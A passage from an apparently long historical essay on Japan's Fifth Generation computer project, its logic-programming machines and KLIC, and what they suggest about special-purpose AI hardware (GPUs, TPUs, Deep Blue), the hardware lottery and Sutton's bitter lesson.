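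Van Roy's figures support Warren on the PSI, though the result depends on the Prolog compiler. The PSI-II scored 16, and SICStus Prolog, compiling to machine code on a SPARCstation, scored 17, so an ordinary workstation with an established Prolog system had caught up with the PSI-II. The PSI-III of 1990 was two to three times as fast as the PSI-II, which would put it between 32 and 48. Desktop machines exceeded that only with research compilers such as Aquarius and Parma. Warren worded his suggestion about the PIMs as a guess.

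Warren had a stake in the argument, since his group was developing a rival system, Andorra-I, that found parallelism in logic programs automatically. He regretted that ICOT had made programmers express the parallelism themselves. He thought KL1 was too low-level for most users and too high-level to be the bottom layer of a system. He also thought ICOT had put too much effort into hardware and operating systems and too little into knowledge processing, which was supposed to be the project's purpose.

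Part of the reason was how the ministry had organized the work. Warren wrote that a plan with fixed phases and promised machines suited industrial development better than ten years of basic research, and that it seemed to have kept ICOT from changing direction. *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, by Haridi and Sundström of the Swedish Institute of Computer Science, argued that with a fixed deadline and staff on loan from companies, ICOT could not get the most out of both science and industry. ICOT had already committed to delivering inference machines when fast RISC processors appeared in the mid-1980s.

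Wolfgang Bibel of the Technical University of Darmstadt disagreed with Warren about the long run. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) said he was convinced that machines dedicated to a style of programming would ultimately become crucial, above all for logic. He accepted that for the moment general-purpose machines were improving so fast that they made up for being unspecialized before a special machine was even ready. He also raised the possibility that general-purpose parallel machines might have served as well as the PIMs. He could only speculate about what a proper experiment would find, but said he would be extremely surprised if specialization made no difference. He also complained that people who compared machines forgot the programmers' time that a logic language saved.

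That last point supports the language more than the hardware, because a programmer saves the same time if the program runs on a workstation. The rest of Bibel's forecast depends on general processors slowing down at some point, but he didn't say when. Another evaluator, Sten-Åke Tärnlund, took a middle position in the *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*. He thought that either building machines or buying them was justifiable, and that Japan was an excellent place to build them because of its strength in hardware.

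Evan Tick of the University of Oregon had worked at ICOT for a year as a visitor. Tick (1992) conceded in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that one could criticize ICOT for naively trying to leapfrog RISC microprocessors, which got faster every year. Building the PIMs had given Japanese companies some experience in designing processors, but he admitted that they could presumably have gained it from a more conventional design.

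His defence was that ICOT had started from a language for parallel symbolic programs and worked down to the hardware, while makers of ordinary parallel computers had started from the hardware and added software support for parallel programs bit by bit. Tick illustrated the difference with wormhole routing, a hardware technique in which the front of a message moves on to the next link before the rest has arrived, and constraint languages, which let a programmer state conditions, such as equations, that the answer must satisfy. ICOT's PIM/m had both, whereas Intel's parallel machines did not yet have a constraint language. Tick thought that ICOT's people had more programming experience and the hardware makers had more market share, but he did not claim to know which would matter more. He also granted that hardware techniques were easier to copy and sell.

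### KLIC, or KL1 without the special machines

During its follow-on project, which ran from April 1993 to March 1995, ICOT carried out something close to the experiment that Bibel had in mind. In *Parallel Basic Software* (1994), Takashi Chikayama, who had led the work on the PIMs' operating system, lists the drawbacks that had kept others from using the machines. They had many experimental features whose cost nobody had properly considered, they ran only one high-level language, and their operating system was unfamiliar to newcomers. In a later paper with Tetsuro Fujise, he said that the designers had disregarded cost-performance.

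ICOT's new system for Unix computers, KLIC, translated KL1 programs into C, which an ordinary C compiler then compiled. KLIC could not use the PIM's tag circuits, so it kept its tags in the lowest two bits of each pointer, as Lisp systems on ordinary workstations did. It also dropped the bit that every PIM kept in each pointer to show whether anything else referred to the same object. If nothing did, the PIM could reuse the object's memory at once.

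ICOT then ran the sequential part of KLIC on the PIM/p, the largest of its own parallel machines. This allowed an unusually clean comparison between two implementations of the same language on the same processor. The original implementation used the special instructions and circuits, while KLIC's C-compiler output used only simple RISC-like instructions. On average the two were about equally fast, which Chikayama calls unexpected. The original had already more than doubled in speed during the two years of the follow-on project, so it was not a rough first version.

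He suspected three reasons:

- The original was ready to share memory with other processors at any moment and paid for that readiness even when it ran alone. KLIC's sequential version did not.
- Reusing memory at once turned out to be a false economy. Keeping lists of free cells cost more than simply taking the next cell and collecting garbage later.
- The original used 64 bits for a pointer and KLIC used 32, so more of KLIC's data fitted into the cache.

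KLIC was much slower when a goal had to stop and wait for a value, because it kept its programs small by sending every kind of interruption in a module through a single exit. Few application programs had goals wait often enough for this to matter.

The first of Chikayama's reasons limits what the experiment proves, because part of the original's handicap was work that any parallel system must do. The experiment shows that, on one processor, the special hardware and the software written for it together produced no net gain over a C compiler, but not that tag circuits were worthless. Chikayama drew a more favourable conclusion. On Unix workstations KLIC ran about twice as fast as machine code from SICStus Prolog, mainly because KL1 has no backtracking to prepare for. He reasoned that if the original PIM implementation could keep up with KLIC, it must have been reasonably efficient.

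*The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (Kumon and Hatazawa, 1994) compared the two systems in detail on the PIM/p, counting instructions in both for small programs. A simulation of the game of Life gave very different results from `append`, so the average hides differences between programs. The paper also tested KLIC on several processors, where its speed depended entirely on PVM, the free software it used to pass messages between machines.

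The workstations were much faster in absolute terms. Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project*, reports that KLIC ran at 2 million LIPS on a Sun SPARCstation 10 and 3.7 million on a workstation with Digital's Alpha processor. ICOT had rated a PIM/p processor at 300,000 to 600,000 LIPS on `append`. Uchida doesn't name his test program. If it was the usual naive reverse, which is mostly `append`, one Alpha was as fast as 6 to 12 PIM/p processors. At that rate, 68 Alphas would have equalled the 250 million LIPS that ICOT claimed for all 512 PIM/p processors, if communication had taken no time.

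### Where the parallel machines still had an advantage

The PIMs' special design was harder to replace for communication. Chikayama and his colleagues had controlled everything on the PIMs down to the circuits that carried messages. On commercial machines messages took longer, and the operating system added further delay. PIMOS, the PIM operating system, kept all the data for its table service in one process. For KLIC, ICOT had to spread the tables over several processors and keep copies close to the programs that used them.

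KL1 programs also needed messages that could interrupt a busy processor, but on many commercial parallel computers a program could detect a message only by stopping to check for one. *You will never look back to my calls* (Chikayama and Fujise, 1998) describes moving KLIC to a range of machines. Most parallel programs of the time did scientific calculations, in which the programmer can work out in advance what each processor will send and to whom. This isn't possible in a proof search, where one processor may suddenly need part of a data structure that another holds, or may produce a result that makes another's work pointless.

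KL1 programs already checked regularly whether they had reached the end of their free memory, and KLIC used this check to handle messages. When a message arrived, KLIC changed the recorded end of memory to a false, low value. At its next check the program appeared to have run out of memory and jumped to the garbage collector's entry point, where code checked for messages and handled them. This required almost no extra instructions, but it worked only where something could change the value as soon as the message arrived. On other machines KLIC had to use timers, or count reductions and look for messages every so often. Counting added about four instructions to each reduction, which itself took a few dozen.

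Chikayama and Fujise blamed operating systems for this. They believed that Unix already had a suitable mechanism, but that its makers had failed to connect it to the services that needed it. The PIMs also had considerable delays between processors, even with special circuits, and programmers had to keep data close to where it was used.

### What the project left behind

The Fifth Generation project wound down quickly. Uchida gives the budget and staff for its last two years and for the follow-on project:

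| Fiscal year | Budget | People at ICOT | People at partner companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | ¥7.2 billion | 90 | 500 |
| 1992 | ¥3.6 billion | 60 | 200 |
| 1993 | ¥1.3 billion | 40 | 50 |
| 1994 | ¥1.3 billion | 40 | 50 |

A ministry-appointed committee thought the results were good academically but too far from the market for computer companies to turn into products within a few years. ICOT therefore aimed its software at universities. By late 1994, more than 2,100 people had copied over 12,000 files from its free software collection, and dozens of universities in Japan and abroad were using KLIC to teach parallel programming. These are respectable numbers for a research laboratory, though some of the copied files may never have been used.

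The applications had mixed success. The theorem prover MGTP proved previously open results about quasigroups, algebraic structures whose multiplication tables are Latin squares. Uchida claimed that it was the fastest prover of its kind in the world. ICOT also moved the database system Kappa to Unix, but had to rewrite its lowest layers in C before it was nearly as fast as ordinary databases. This supports Warren's complaint that KL1 was too high-level for the lowest layers of a system.

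Warren considered Guarded Horn Clauses, from which ICOT developed KL1, the most elegant of the parallel logic languages. His own Andorra-I included the "flat" version of the language alongside Prolog. He thought the project had greatly helped logic programming abroad, where governments and companies set up institutes partly in response to it. One was ECRC, which designed the KCM.

Tick believed that most foreign observers had missed the project's main result, the training of a generation of computer scientists. Engineers from rival companies had worked together at ICOT, emailed colleagues overseas and published papers, all unusual in Japanese industry in the early 1980s. Several then changed employers, which surprised some companies. Uchida counted about 30 researchers who moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993, many with doctorates for their work on the project. Tick offered his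 remarks as opinion and had no comparison group. He wondered whether the network of researchers would last without another project to renew it, and he wanted Japan to found a permanent institute of computer science. ICOT's research centre was due to close in March 1995.

Prolog remained in use without special hardware. The makers of SICStus Prolog report that a later version ran naive reverse at 303 million LIPS on a PC with a 3.6-gigahertz Intel processor. That is more than ICOT claimed for the whole PIM/p, although the benchmark's 30-element list fits in the PC's cache. KLIC also outlived ICOT. Its *ChangeLog* in the Debian Linux source archive has entries from as late as July 1998, when a maintainer recorded that KLIC could now handle programs partly written in Fortran.

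## When special-purpose hardware pays, from the 1980s to today's AI chips

Special circuits made Prolog run 1.60 to 1.70 times as fast as it would have on the same processors without them. The value of this speedup depends on how long it lasts and how many buyers share the cost of designing the circuits.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a special machine starts out A times as fast as ordinary ones, and ordinary machines get faster by a factor of g every year. After t years, ordinary machines are g^t times as fast as they were at the start. They catch up when g^t equals A, which happens after

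```
t = ln A / ln g   years
```

*Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2012), the opening chapter of Hennessy and Patterson's computer architecture textbook, puts the growth in processor speed at about 52 per cent a year from the mid-1980s to 2003. At that rate g is 1.52, so a 1.7-fold lead lasts 1.3 years and a tenfold lead lasts 5.5 years.

Better chip technology alone would have made processors about 35 per cent faster each year. The rest of the improvement came from RISC designs, which overlapped the execution of instructions and kept recently used data in caches. By 2003 these techniques had made processors 7.5 times as fast as technology alone would have, and Lisp and Prolog programs could benefit too.

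Before the mid-1980s, processor performance had grown by only about 25 per cent a year. At that rate, a 1.7-fold lead lasts 2.4 years and a tenfold lead lasts more than ten years. MIT began its Lisp machine in 1974, and Japan's planning committee met from 1979 to 1981, so special-purpose processors were a more reasonable choice when these groups chose them than by the time the machines were on sale.

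A maker could regain its lead with each new model by using newer chips, but new models took years. ICOT's PSI-III came three years after the PSI-II, and Texas Instruments needed up to four years to get from the Explorer to the Explorer II. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) reports that a chip still typically takes two to three years to develop. With a 1.7-fold lead at launch and three years between models, a special-purpose machine is ahead for 1.3 years and behind for the other 1.7. Just before its replacement arrives, it runs at about half the speed of the latest general-purpose machine.

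Even this favors the special machines, because it assumes their chips started out as good as everyone else's and leaves out the gains from better compilers, such as Parma for Prolog.

### Cost and the size of the market

Designing a chip costs about the same whether the maker sells a thousand or a million. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) puts the fixed cost of a special processor at about $80 million with the latest manufacturing technology and $30 million with an older one. The $30 million adds $30 to the cost of each chip if the maker sells a million, but about $4,300 if it sells 7,000, which is one estimate of the number of Lisp machines in use in 1988. Chips were cheaper to design in the 1980s, but a small market still raised the cost of each one.

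Thompson and Spanuth combine the speed lead, the growth rate and the size of the market in one model. For the price of a special processor, a buyer could instead buy a series of ordinary ones, each faster than the last. Call the number of years that this series would cover T. If the first ordinary processor does one unit of work a year, the special one does A × T units over the whole period. The ordinary series does (g^T − 1) / ln g. The special processor is therefore the better buy if

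```
A  ≥  (g^T − 1) / (T × ln g)
```

The model assumes that a buyer keeps an ordinary processor for four years, that either kind costs $50 to manufacture, and that an ordinary one carries another $50 in design and other fixed costs. For N special processors and a design cost of $30 million,

```
T  =  4 × (50 + 30,000,000 / N) / 100   years
```

With a million chips, the special processor costs $80 against $100 for the ordinary one, so T is 3.2 years. From 2000 to 2004 the performance per dollar of ordinary processors grew by 48 per cent a year, so g is 1.48. This gives a break-even lead of 2.0, which means the special processor has to be twice as fast to be worth buying, even though it is cheaper, because the ordinary ones keep improving.

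The table shows how many chips are needed at that growth rate and at the 8 per cent annual rate of 2008 to 2013. The last row applies the same formula to the 1.7-fold gain for Prolog.

| Speed lead | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 1.7 | about 2,400,000 | about 110,000 |

The inputs are modern prices, so the last row is only a rough guide to the 1980s. Still, 2.4 million is more than 300 times the number of Lisp machines in use in 1988.

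The model treats ordinary processors as improving continuously, although a buyer who keeps each one for four years gets the improvement in jumps. This makes special hardware look worse than it is. At small volumes, the model makes special hardware look better than it is. With 81,000 chips, a special processor costs about $420 and breaks even only if the buyer keeps it for nearly 17 years. A buyer who replaced it after four years would have paid four times the price for twice the speed. The figures for large volumes are more believable than those for small ones.

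Software adds to the fixed cost. At Thompson and Spanuth's figure of $11 a line, rewriting a 100,000-line program for a new processor costs about $1 million. They point out that this expense discourages switching in either direction, so customers who have moved to a special processor are less likely to leave it. This probably did little to keep customers on Lisp machines, because companies like Lucid sold Common Lisp for ordinary computers and customers could move many of their programs to those computers.

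Fast growth made general-purpose processors unusual. Thompson and Spanuth compare them with electric motors. In 1917 a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35, and the Hamilton-Beach Company sold a home motor for $11.50 that could drive various appliances. No motor became both cheap and powerful enough to serve every purpose, so manufacturers ended up putting a different one in each appliance.

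### The end of fast growth

After 2003, annual growth in the speed of a single processor fell below 22 per cent, partly because of heat. For decades, smaller transistors had also used less power, so manufacturers could run chips faster without making them hotter, but this stopped working in the mid-2000s. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that higher clock rates needed more power, and chips already used so much that further increases were hard to justify economically.

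The other cause was a shortage of instructions that a processor could carry out at the same time. A processor that starts four instructions per cycle and needs fifteen steps to finish each one can have 60 instructions in progress, about 15 of them branches whose direction it must predict. To waste no more than a tenth of its work, it must predict each branch correctly 99.3 per cent of the time, and few general programs are that predictable. In 2004 Intel cancelled its projects for faster single processors and, like other makers, began putting several processors on each chip.

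Slower growth makes a given lead last longer:

| Period | Growth a year | 1.7-fold lead lasts | Tenfold lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1980s to 2003, speed | 52% | 1.3 years | 5.5 years |
| After 2003, speed of one processor | at most 22% | at least 2.7 years | at least 11.6 years |
| 2008 to 2013, speed per dollar | 8% | 6.9 years | 30 years |

A Prolog processor with a 1.7-fold lead would have had a much better chance in 2010 than in 1990, though it would still have needed about 110,000 buyers. In 1992 Bibel predicted that specialized machines would ultimately become crucial, and he was right that general-purpose processors could not keep improving so quickly. He expected logic to benefit most from specialized machines, but neural networks have benefited more.

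### Graphics processors and matrix multiplication

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers and produces another list, in which each number is a weighted sum of the inputs. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs requires 65,536 multiplications. None of them depends on the result of another, so a chip with enough multipliers could do them all at once. Computing these sums is called matrix multiplication, and it makes up most of the work in a neural network.

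Thompson and Spanuth list four properties that make a calculation suitable for specialized hardware: extensive parallelism, a regular and predictable pattern, few memory accesses, and tolerance for low precision. Matrix multiplication has all four. Unification in Prolog fits them poorly, because the program has to branch on the type of each value and follow references to unpredictable places in memory. Circuits for Prolog and Lisp could only speed up individual steps in a long sequence, so their gains were modest.

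Graphics processors, or GPUs, were the first chips to give neural networks large gains. They were designed to draw images for games and films, which, like running a neural network, means applying the same simple arithmetic to many numbers at once. Thompson and Spanuth compare an Intel server processor, which did 28 calculations in parallel, with Nvidia's P100, which did 3,584 at a third to a half of the clock rate. The P100 could also move almost ten times as much data to and from memory per second, but it took much longer to fetch any particular item. It was therefore fast on predictable work but slow on programs that jumped around in memory.

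Nearly every computer already had a GPU, so people who wanted graphics had paid for the design before anyone trained a neural network on one. Lisp machines had no second market of this kind. Even so, GPUs were so hard to program that for years only the most determined programmers used them for anything except graphics. Nvidia made them easier to program with a language called CUDA. IBM, Sony and Toshiba had less success with Cell, a special processor that went into the PlayStation 3 in 2006. They discontinued the line three years later, partly because it was difficult to program.

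Thompson and Spanuth reproduce Nvidia's own figures, in which GPUs speed up a plasma physics program by 5 times and AlexNet, a neural network for recognizing images, by more than 35 times. AlexNet won a well-known recognition contest in 2012 with an error rate of 16.4 per cent, against 25.8 per cent for the best entry a year earlier. That year Google also used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. Hooker notes that another team did the same task a year later with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

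William Dally, who had criticized ICOT's reliance on a logic language as an artificial constraint, later became Nvidia's chief scientist. Thompson and Spanuth quote him calling neural networks one of the data centre's "big killer applications".

### Google's first tensor processor

Google had considered special chips for its data centres since 2006, but each time it decided against them because the few programs that would benefit could run on spare computers at almost no cost. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), this changed in 2013, when Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres to run its speech recognition networks. Its engineers then designed, built and installed a custom chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in 15 months.

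The first TPU only ran networks that Google had already trained on GPUs. Engineers call this step inference, but it is unrelated to logical inference in Prolog. The chip's central component was a grid of 256 by 256 units, each of which could multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the result to a running total. With 65,536 units each doing two operations per cycle, at 700 million cycles per second, the chip could reach 92 trillion operations per second.

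Reading from memory uses far more power than arithmetic, so the designers arranged the grid to read each number as rarely as possible. The chip loaded the network's weights into the grid and left them there. Inputs entered from the left and moved one unit further each cycle, and each unit multiplied the passing input by its own weight, so a single read of an input served a whole row of units. Because software fixed the order of the work in advance, the chip did not need caches or circuits for predicting branches, and its control logic took up only 2 per cent of its area.

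Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel server processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU, both of which Google had in its data centres at the time. Their six test programs represented 95 per cent of the company's inference work.

| TPU speed compared with | Intel processor | K80 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by Google's actual use | 29.2 | 15.3 |
| Unweighted geometric mean | 14.5 | 13.2 |
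| Slowest of the six programs | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Fastest result on any of the six | 71 | 60 |

The TPU's advantage varied widely between programs. On its worst program it barely beat the Intel processor, because it spent most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. On average it reached less than a quarter of its peak speed. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that faster memory of the kind in the K80 would have roughly tripled its average speed, before allowing for time spent exchanging data with the server. They worked for Google and were assessing their own design, but the comparison was hard to tune for, since the programs were in daily use and had to answer within strict time limits. On the program for which they give details, the limit was 7 milliseconds, within which the TPU could work at 80 per cent of its maximum rate, the Intel processor at 42 per cent and the GPU at 37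 per cent.

At 52 per cent growth a year, ordinary processors would have needed about eight years to make up a 29-fold lead. Google also avoided several problems that had hurt the Lisp machine companies. It was its own customer, so it knew how many chips it needed. The TPU plugged into existing servers, which went on running everything else. The six neural network programs were only 100 to 1,500 lines long and were written in a language that also ran on GPUs, so moving them took very little work. Prolog coprocessors such as the KCM had also plugged into ordinary computers, but they offered a much smaller gain to far fewer users.

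Other specialized chips have achieved greater gains on narrower tasks. Darwin, a processor that assembles genomes from long fragments of DNA, is up to 15,000 times as fast as an ordinary processor, its designers report in *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*. They add that most applications need changes before such hardware can speed them up much.

In 2018, for the first time, specialized processors supplied more of the computing power added to the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers than general-purpose processors did. Less than a fifth of the area of an iPhone's main chip was then general-purpose. AI chips now gain less from smaller transistors than they used to. For work such as running large language models, moving a large chip from a 12-nanometre manufacturing process to a 3-nanometre one brings at best a 2.9-fold improvement, compared with the eightfold improvement predicted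 by the usual rule of thumb. Better specialization could make up part of the difference. On paper, a more specialized 12-nanometre design could outperform Nvidia's A100 and H100, which use 7- and 5-nanometre processes.

### The hardware lottery

Neural networks benefited from chips designed for games. Hooker argues in her essay that such accidents often decide which research ideas succeed. She calls it the hardware lottery when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

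Neural networks are her main example. By her account, researchers had backpropagation, the main training method, in the 1960s and reinvented it twice. By 1989 they were using it to train networks to recognize images, but most of the field took about three more decades to accept deep networks as promising. Ordinary processors fetched data through a single channel and could not train networks of many layers. Some researchers built special chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but the chips were short-lived because, much as with Lisp machines, there was no consumer market to pay for repeated redesigns.

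In Hooker's account, Lisp and Prolog were early winners. She lists the Fifth Generation computers among machines of the 1980s and 1990s whose designers favoured symbolic languages and which suited neural networks poorly. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to know Lisp or Prolog, and both were awkward for writing neural networks. She thinks symbolic AI stayed popular for so long partly because it fitted the languages and hardware that researchers had.

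She worries that specialized chips now make the next unusual idea harder to try. She cites work from 2019 on capsule networks, a design for image recognition that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because it included operations other than matrix multiplication. Hardware makers need a use that will last more than three years, so they build for methods that are already popular.

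The history before 2000 gives little support to the idea that logic programming, too, lost a hardware lottery. Prolog had its own processors, and when ordinary processors overtook them, Prolog programs moved to the ordinary ones and shared in their speed gains of 52 per cent a year. Lack of speed is therefore unlikely to be the main reason AI researchers turned away from logic. Faster machines also would not have supplied the discoveries about common sense that McCarthy thought were missing.

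The hardware lottery fits the years since about 2005 better. GPUs are slow at the unpredictable branching and memory access that logic programs need, so those programs have mostly stayed on ordinary processors. Thompson and Spanuth call this the slow lane of computing. A researcher who now compares a neural network with a logic program is also comparing hardware that companies have redesigned for neural networks with ordinary processors that are improving slowly.

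Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. For logic programming, the closest thing to an experiment is the Fifth Generation project, which built machines around a logic language for eleven years. It achieved no breakthrough in knowledge processing, but it was a fairly weak experiment because, as Warren complained, ICOT put too little effort into knowledge processing.

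## Sutton's bitter lesson and what these machines say about it

ICOT got much further with its computers than with the knowledge they were supposed to reason from. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has described a pattern in the history of AI that might explain this. His short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that general methods that make use of computation win in the long run by a large margin. It does not mention Lisp machines or the Fifth Generation project.

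### The argument

Sutton's reasoning depends on the falling cost of computing. During a typical research project the available computing power hardly changes, so researchers improve their results by building in what they know about the problem. Over a slightly longer period computing becomes much cheaper, and a method that can use the extra power overtakes theirs. Researchers could in principle pursue both, but time spent on one is time lost to the other. Built-in knowledge also tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to scale. He finds the same four steps in one field after another:

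1. Researchers build human knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researchers.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even holds it back.
4. A breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that uses far more computation, through search or learning.

In Sutton's view, search and learning are the two methods that keep improving however much computation they get. A search program tries many courses of action and compares the results, while a learning program adjusts itself using examples or its own experience. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI researchers used to call such methods "weak" because they relied only on general principles, and called methods that drew on human knowledge "strong".

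He gives four main cases:

| Field | What researchers built in | What overtook it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, then deep learning | From the 1970s |
| Chess | Understanding of the game's special structure | Deep search | 1997 |
| Vision | Edges, simple solid shapes, hand-designed features | Deep neural networks | 2012 |
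| Go | Knowledge of the game, to reduce the need for search | Search combined with learning from self-play | 2016 |

The date for vision is when AlexNet won the image recognition contest, and the date for Go is when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo first beat one of the world's best players. Sutton says only that Go followed chess by about 20 years.

Sutton expects the pattern to continue because he thinks the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to capture in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetry. He therefore argues that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover this complexity. But he chose his examples and does not count the fields in which built-in knowledge held up. The examples show that the pattern has occurred several times, but not how often it occurs.

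### Deep Blue's chess chips

One of Sutton's examples is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, and he notes that it used special hardware. Its 480 custom chips supplied most of its computing power. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), by their designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, explains how the system divided the work.

A chess program looks at each legal move, each possible reply, and so on to a certain depth. It scores the positions it reaches and works backward, assuming that each side will choose its best move. A basic Deep Blue search went about 12 moves deep, counting both players' moves. Thirty ordinary IBM processors searched the first eight in software, and the chess chips searched the last four, which contained more than 99 per cent of the positions.

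A general-purpose processor could need up to 40,000 instructions to process one chess position, while IBM's chess chip took about ten clock cycles. Each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, which Hsu equates with 100 billion ordinary instructions a second. That was a hundred times the speed of a processor that executed a billion instructions a second. At 52 per cent growth a year, ordinary processors would have needed eleven years to close that gap, but little more than one year to close the 1.7-fold lead of the Prolog processors. IBM also didn't have to find thousands of buyers for its chips, because it needed them for a match.

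Human knowledge mattered more in computer chess than Sutton suggests. Deep Blue needed search on an enormous scale, but its designers did not think search was enough. In its first match against Kasparov, in 1996, Deep Blue was level after four games, but he had found its weaknesses and won the last two. For the rematch, Hsu and his colleagues decided to put as much adjustable chess knowledge on the chip as they could and to treat speed as secondary. They could have made the system two to four times as fast with more work on the software, but spent the time on chess knowledge instead. Between games, they also changed how much weight the chips gave to different features of a position.

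Stockfish, the strongest chess program since 2020, improved by replacing human judgement with a learned network, which is the change Sutton recommends. Its search was already excellent, but its scoring of positions depended on what its developers understood about chess. They replaced this scoring with a neural network hundreds of times smaller than the one in Leela, a rival that had learned chess by playing itself. Stockfish then beat Leela, and it can run on a phone. Breunig's *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* presents Stockfish as a counterexample to the lesson. Breunig is right that the larger model lost, but the smaller one that beat it was also learned.

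### The three bets of the Fifth Generation project

*Biography Summary*, a short biography of the ICOT researcher Koichi Furukawa, gives the project's aim as new technologies for "knowledge information processing on parallel inference machines based on logic programming". With this aim, ICOT bet that AI needed special hardware, that logic could be the common language of the whole system, and that computers could become intelligent by reasoning from knowledge that people had written down.

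The bet on hand-written knowledge fits Sutton's lesson best. Expert systems were useful early on but hard to extend. People had to write and maintain the rules, and, as McCarthy pointed out in 1983, nobody knew how to write down common sense. Later, systems that learned from data did much of what researchers had hoped rules would do.

ICOT provides weaker evidence, because it put too little effort into knowledge processing to test the idea thoroughly. One of its best results, the theorem prover MGTP, relied on search, a method Sutton favours.

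Sutton compares methods, so his lesson doesn't directly apply to special hardware, which only runs them. Deep Blue's chips ran a search, and today's graphics and tensor processors run learning programs. ICOT's machines lost because their circuits gave a small speedup and had few users. Carl Hewitt, a computer scientist and longtime critic of logic programming, claims in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) that the ministry's strategy backfired because Japanese companies refused to turn ICOT's hardware into products. But Mitsubishi sold one of ICOT's machines, the PSI workstation, from 1986.

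Researchers disagree about whether the bet on logic failed. Robert Kowalski of Imperial College London, one of the founders of logic programming, argued in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation* that logic had much to offer databases and software specification as well as AI, and that it suited parallel computers. Hewitt objects that the rule notation cannot adequately express some logical reasoning, such as constructing the set of everything that satisfies a condition, but he credits the project with rightly emphasizing concurrency.

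ICOT also narrowed this bet over time. Its parallel language gave up Prolog's automatic search, and Ueda concedes in *Concurrent Logic/Constraint Programming* that many people think such languages have little to do with the rest of logic programming. ICOT ended up testing mostly whether logic made a good language for writing parallel programs.

Sutton's lesson counts against logic as a theory of how minds represent the world, because that is the kind of simple account he tells researchers not to build in. The lesson does not apply to logic as a notation for programs, since a programmer can write a search program in logic, as ICOT's programmers did with MGTP. Work on logic languages continues, and *GLP* (Shapiro, 2026) proposes a new concurrent one for AI, more than forty years after Shapiro's Concurrent Prolog.

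### The same programs on cheaper machines

In Sutton's fourth step an opposing method wins, but that did not happen when the special machines lost out around 1990. The Parma compiler let Prolog run on an ordinary workstation, KLIC did the same for ICOT's own language, and former Symbolics customers could buy Common Lisp for a Sun. None of this involved learning, and some of the gain came from better compilers rather than extra computing power.

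Special circuits and built-in knowledge are still alike in that both give a one-time gain, which steadily cheaper computing can overtake. But when ordinary processors replaced the special ones, Lisp and Prolog programs moved to them and ran faster, whereas learning made many hand-written programs obsolete.

Rule-based AI therefore benefited from cheap computing too. On a PC, SICStus Prolog eventually ran about 7,500 times as fast as the best Prolog system available when Japan announced its project. If slow computers had been the main obstacle for hand-written rules, this speedup should have made those rules much more successful. It did not, which gives some support to Sutton's claim that knowledge-based systems level off. The support is limited because funding and interest had also fallen, and fewer people were trying.

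The change from hand-written rules to learned models followed a different timetable from the change in hardware. In speech recognition it began before anyone sold a Lisp machine. According to Sutton, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of language and the voice in a competition DARPA sponsored in the 1970s. Statistics then spread through the rest of language processing over several decades. Deep networks won the image recognition contest in 2012, nineteen years after Symbolics filed for bankruptcy, and AlphaGo followed in 2016.

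OpenAI's language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020. A 2026 essay on the economics website Econlib cites it and its successors as evidence for Sutton's bitter lesson, because they used a generic design and trained on vast amounts of text, while earlier language systems emphasized linguistic rules and symbolic structure.

### Brooks's objections

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had led MIT's AI laboratory, replied to Sutton's essay about a week later. *A Better Lesson* argues that deep learning has mostly moved the human work elsewhere. For example, the designers of image-labeling networks built in the idea that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks thinks that making a network learn this would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

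He says networks also make mistakes because of what their designers leave out. People see a red sign as red in almost any light, but one network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a speed limit sign. Collecting millions more labelled pictures might fix this, but then people would be supplying the knowledge through the labels. People also have to choose each network's design and how to train it.

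Sutton had already conceded some of this, since he says that modern vision networks still use convolution, the technique Brooks describes, and certain other built-in regularities. He claims they need far less built-in structure than earlier systems did. In 2025 he also accepted Patel's milder reading, that tuning by human researchers works but scales much worse than computation. Brooks's examples are compatible with that reading.

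The milder version gives researchers little help in deciding how much structure to keep. A commenter on Brooks's post suggested building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, but admitted it was not obvious how to do this. The assumption that objects can appear anywhere in a picture probably meets this standard, which may be why it lasted longer than hand-designed features.

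Brooks also objected to the amount of data, money and power that large networks need. A network may need billions of examples to learn something that a person learns from a handful, and only very large companies can afford to train the biggest networks. He put the power used by a self-driving car's computers at 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. He also noted that Moore's law was slowing, which threatens Sutton's premise that computing will keep getting cheaper. Special chips could help, but he feared that they would lock researchers into particular kinds of network. Hooker later raised a similar concern in her essay on the hardware lottery.

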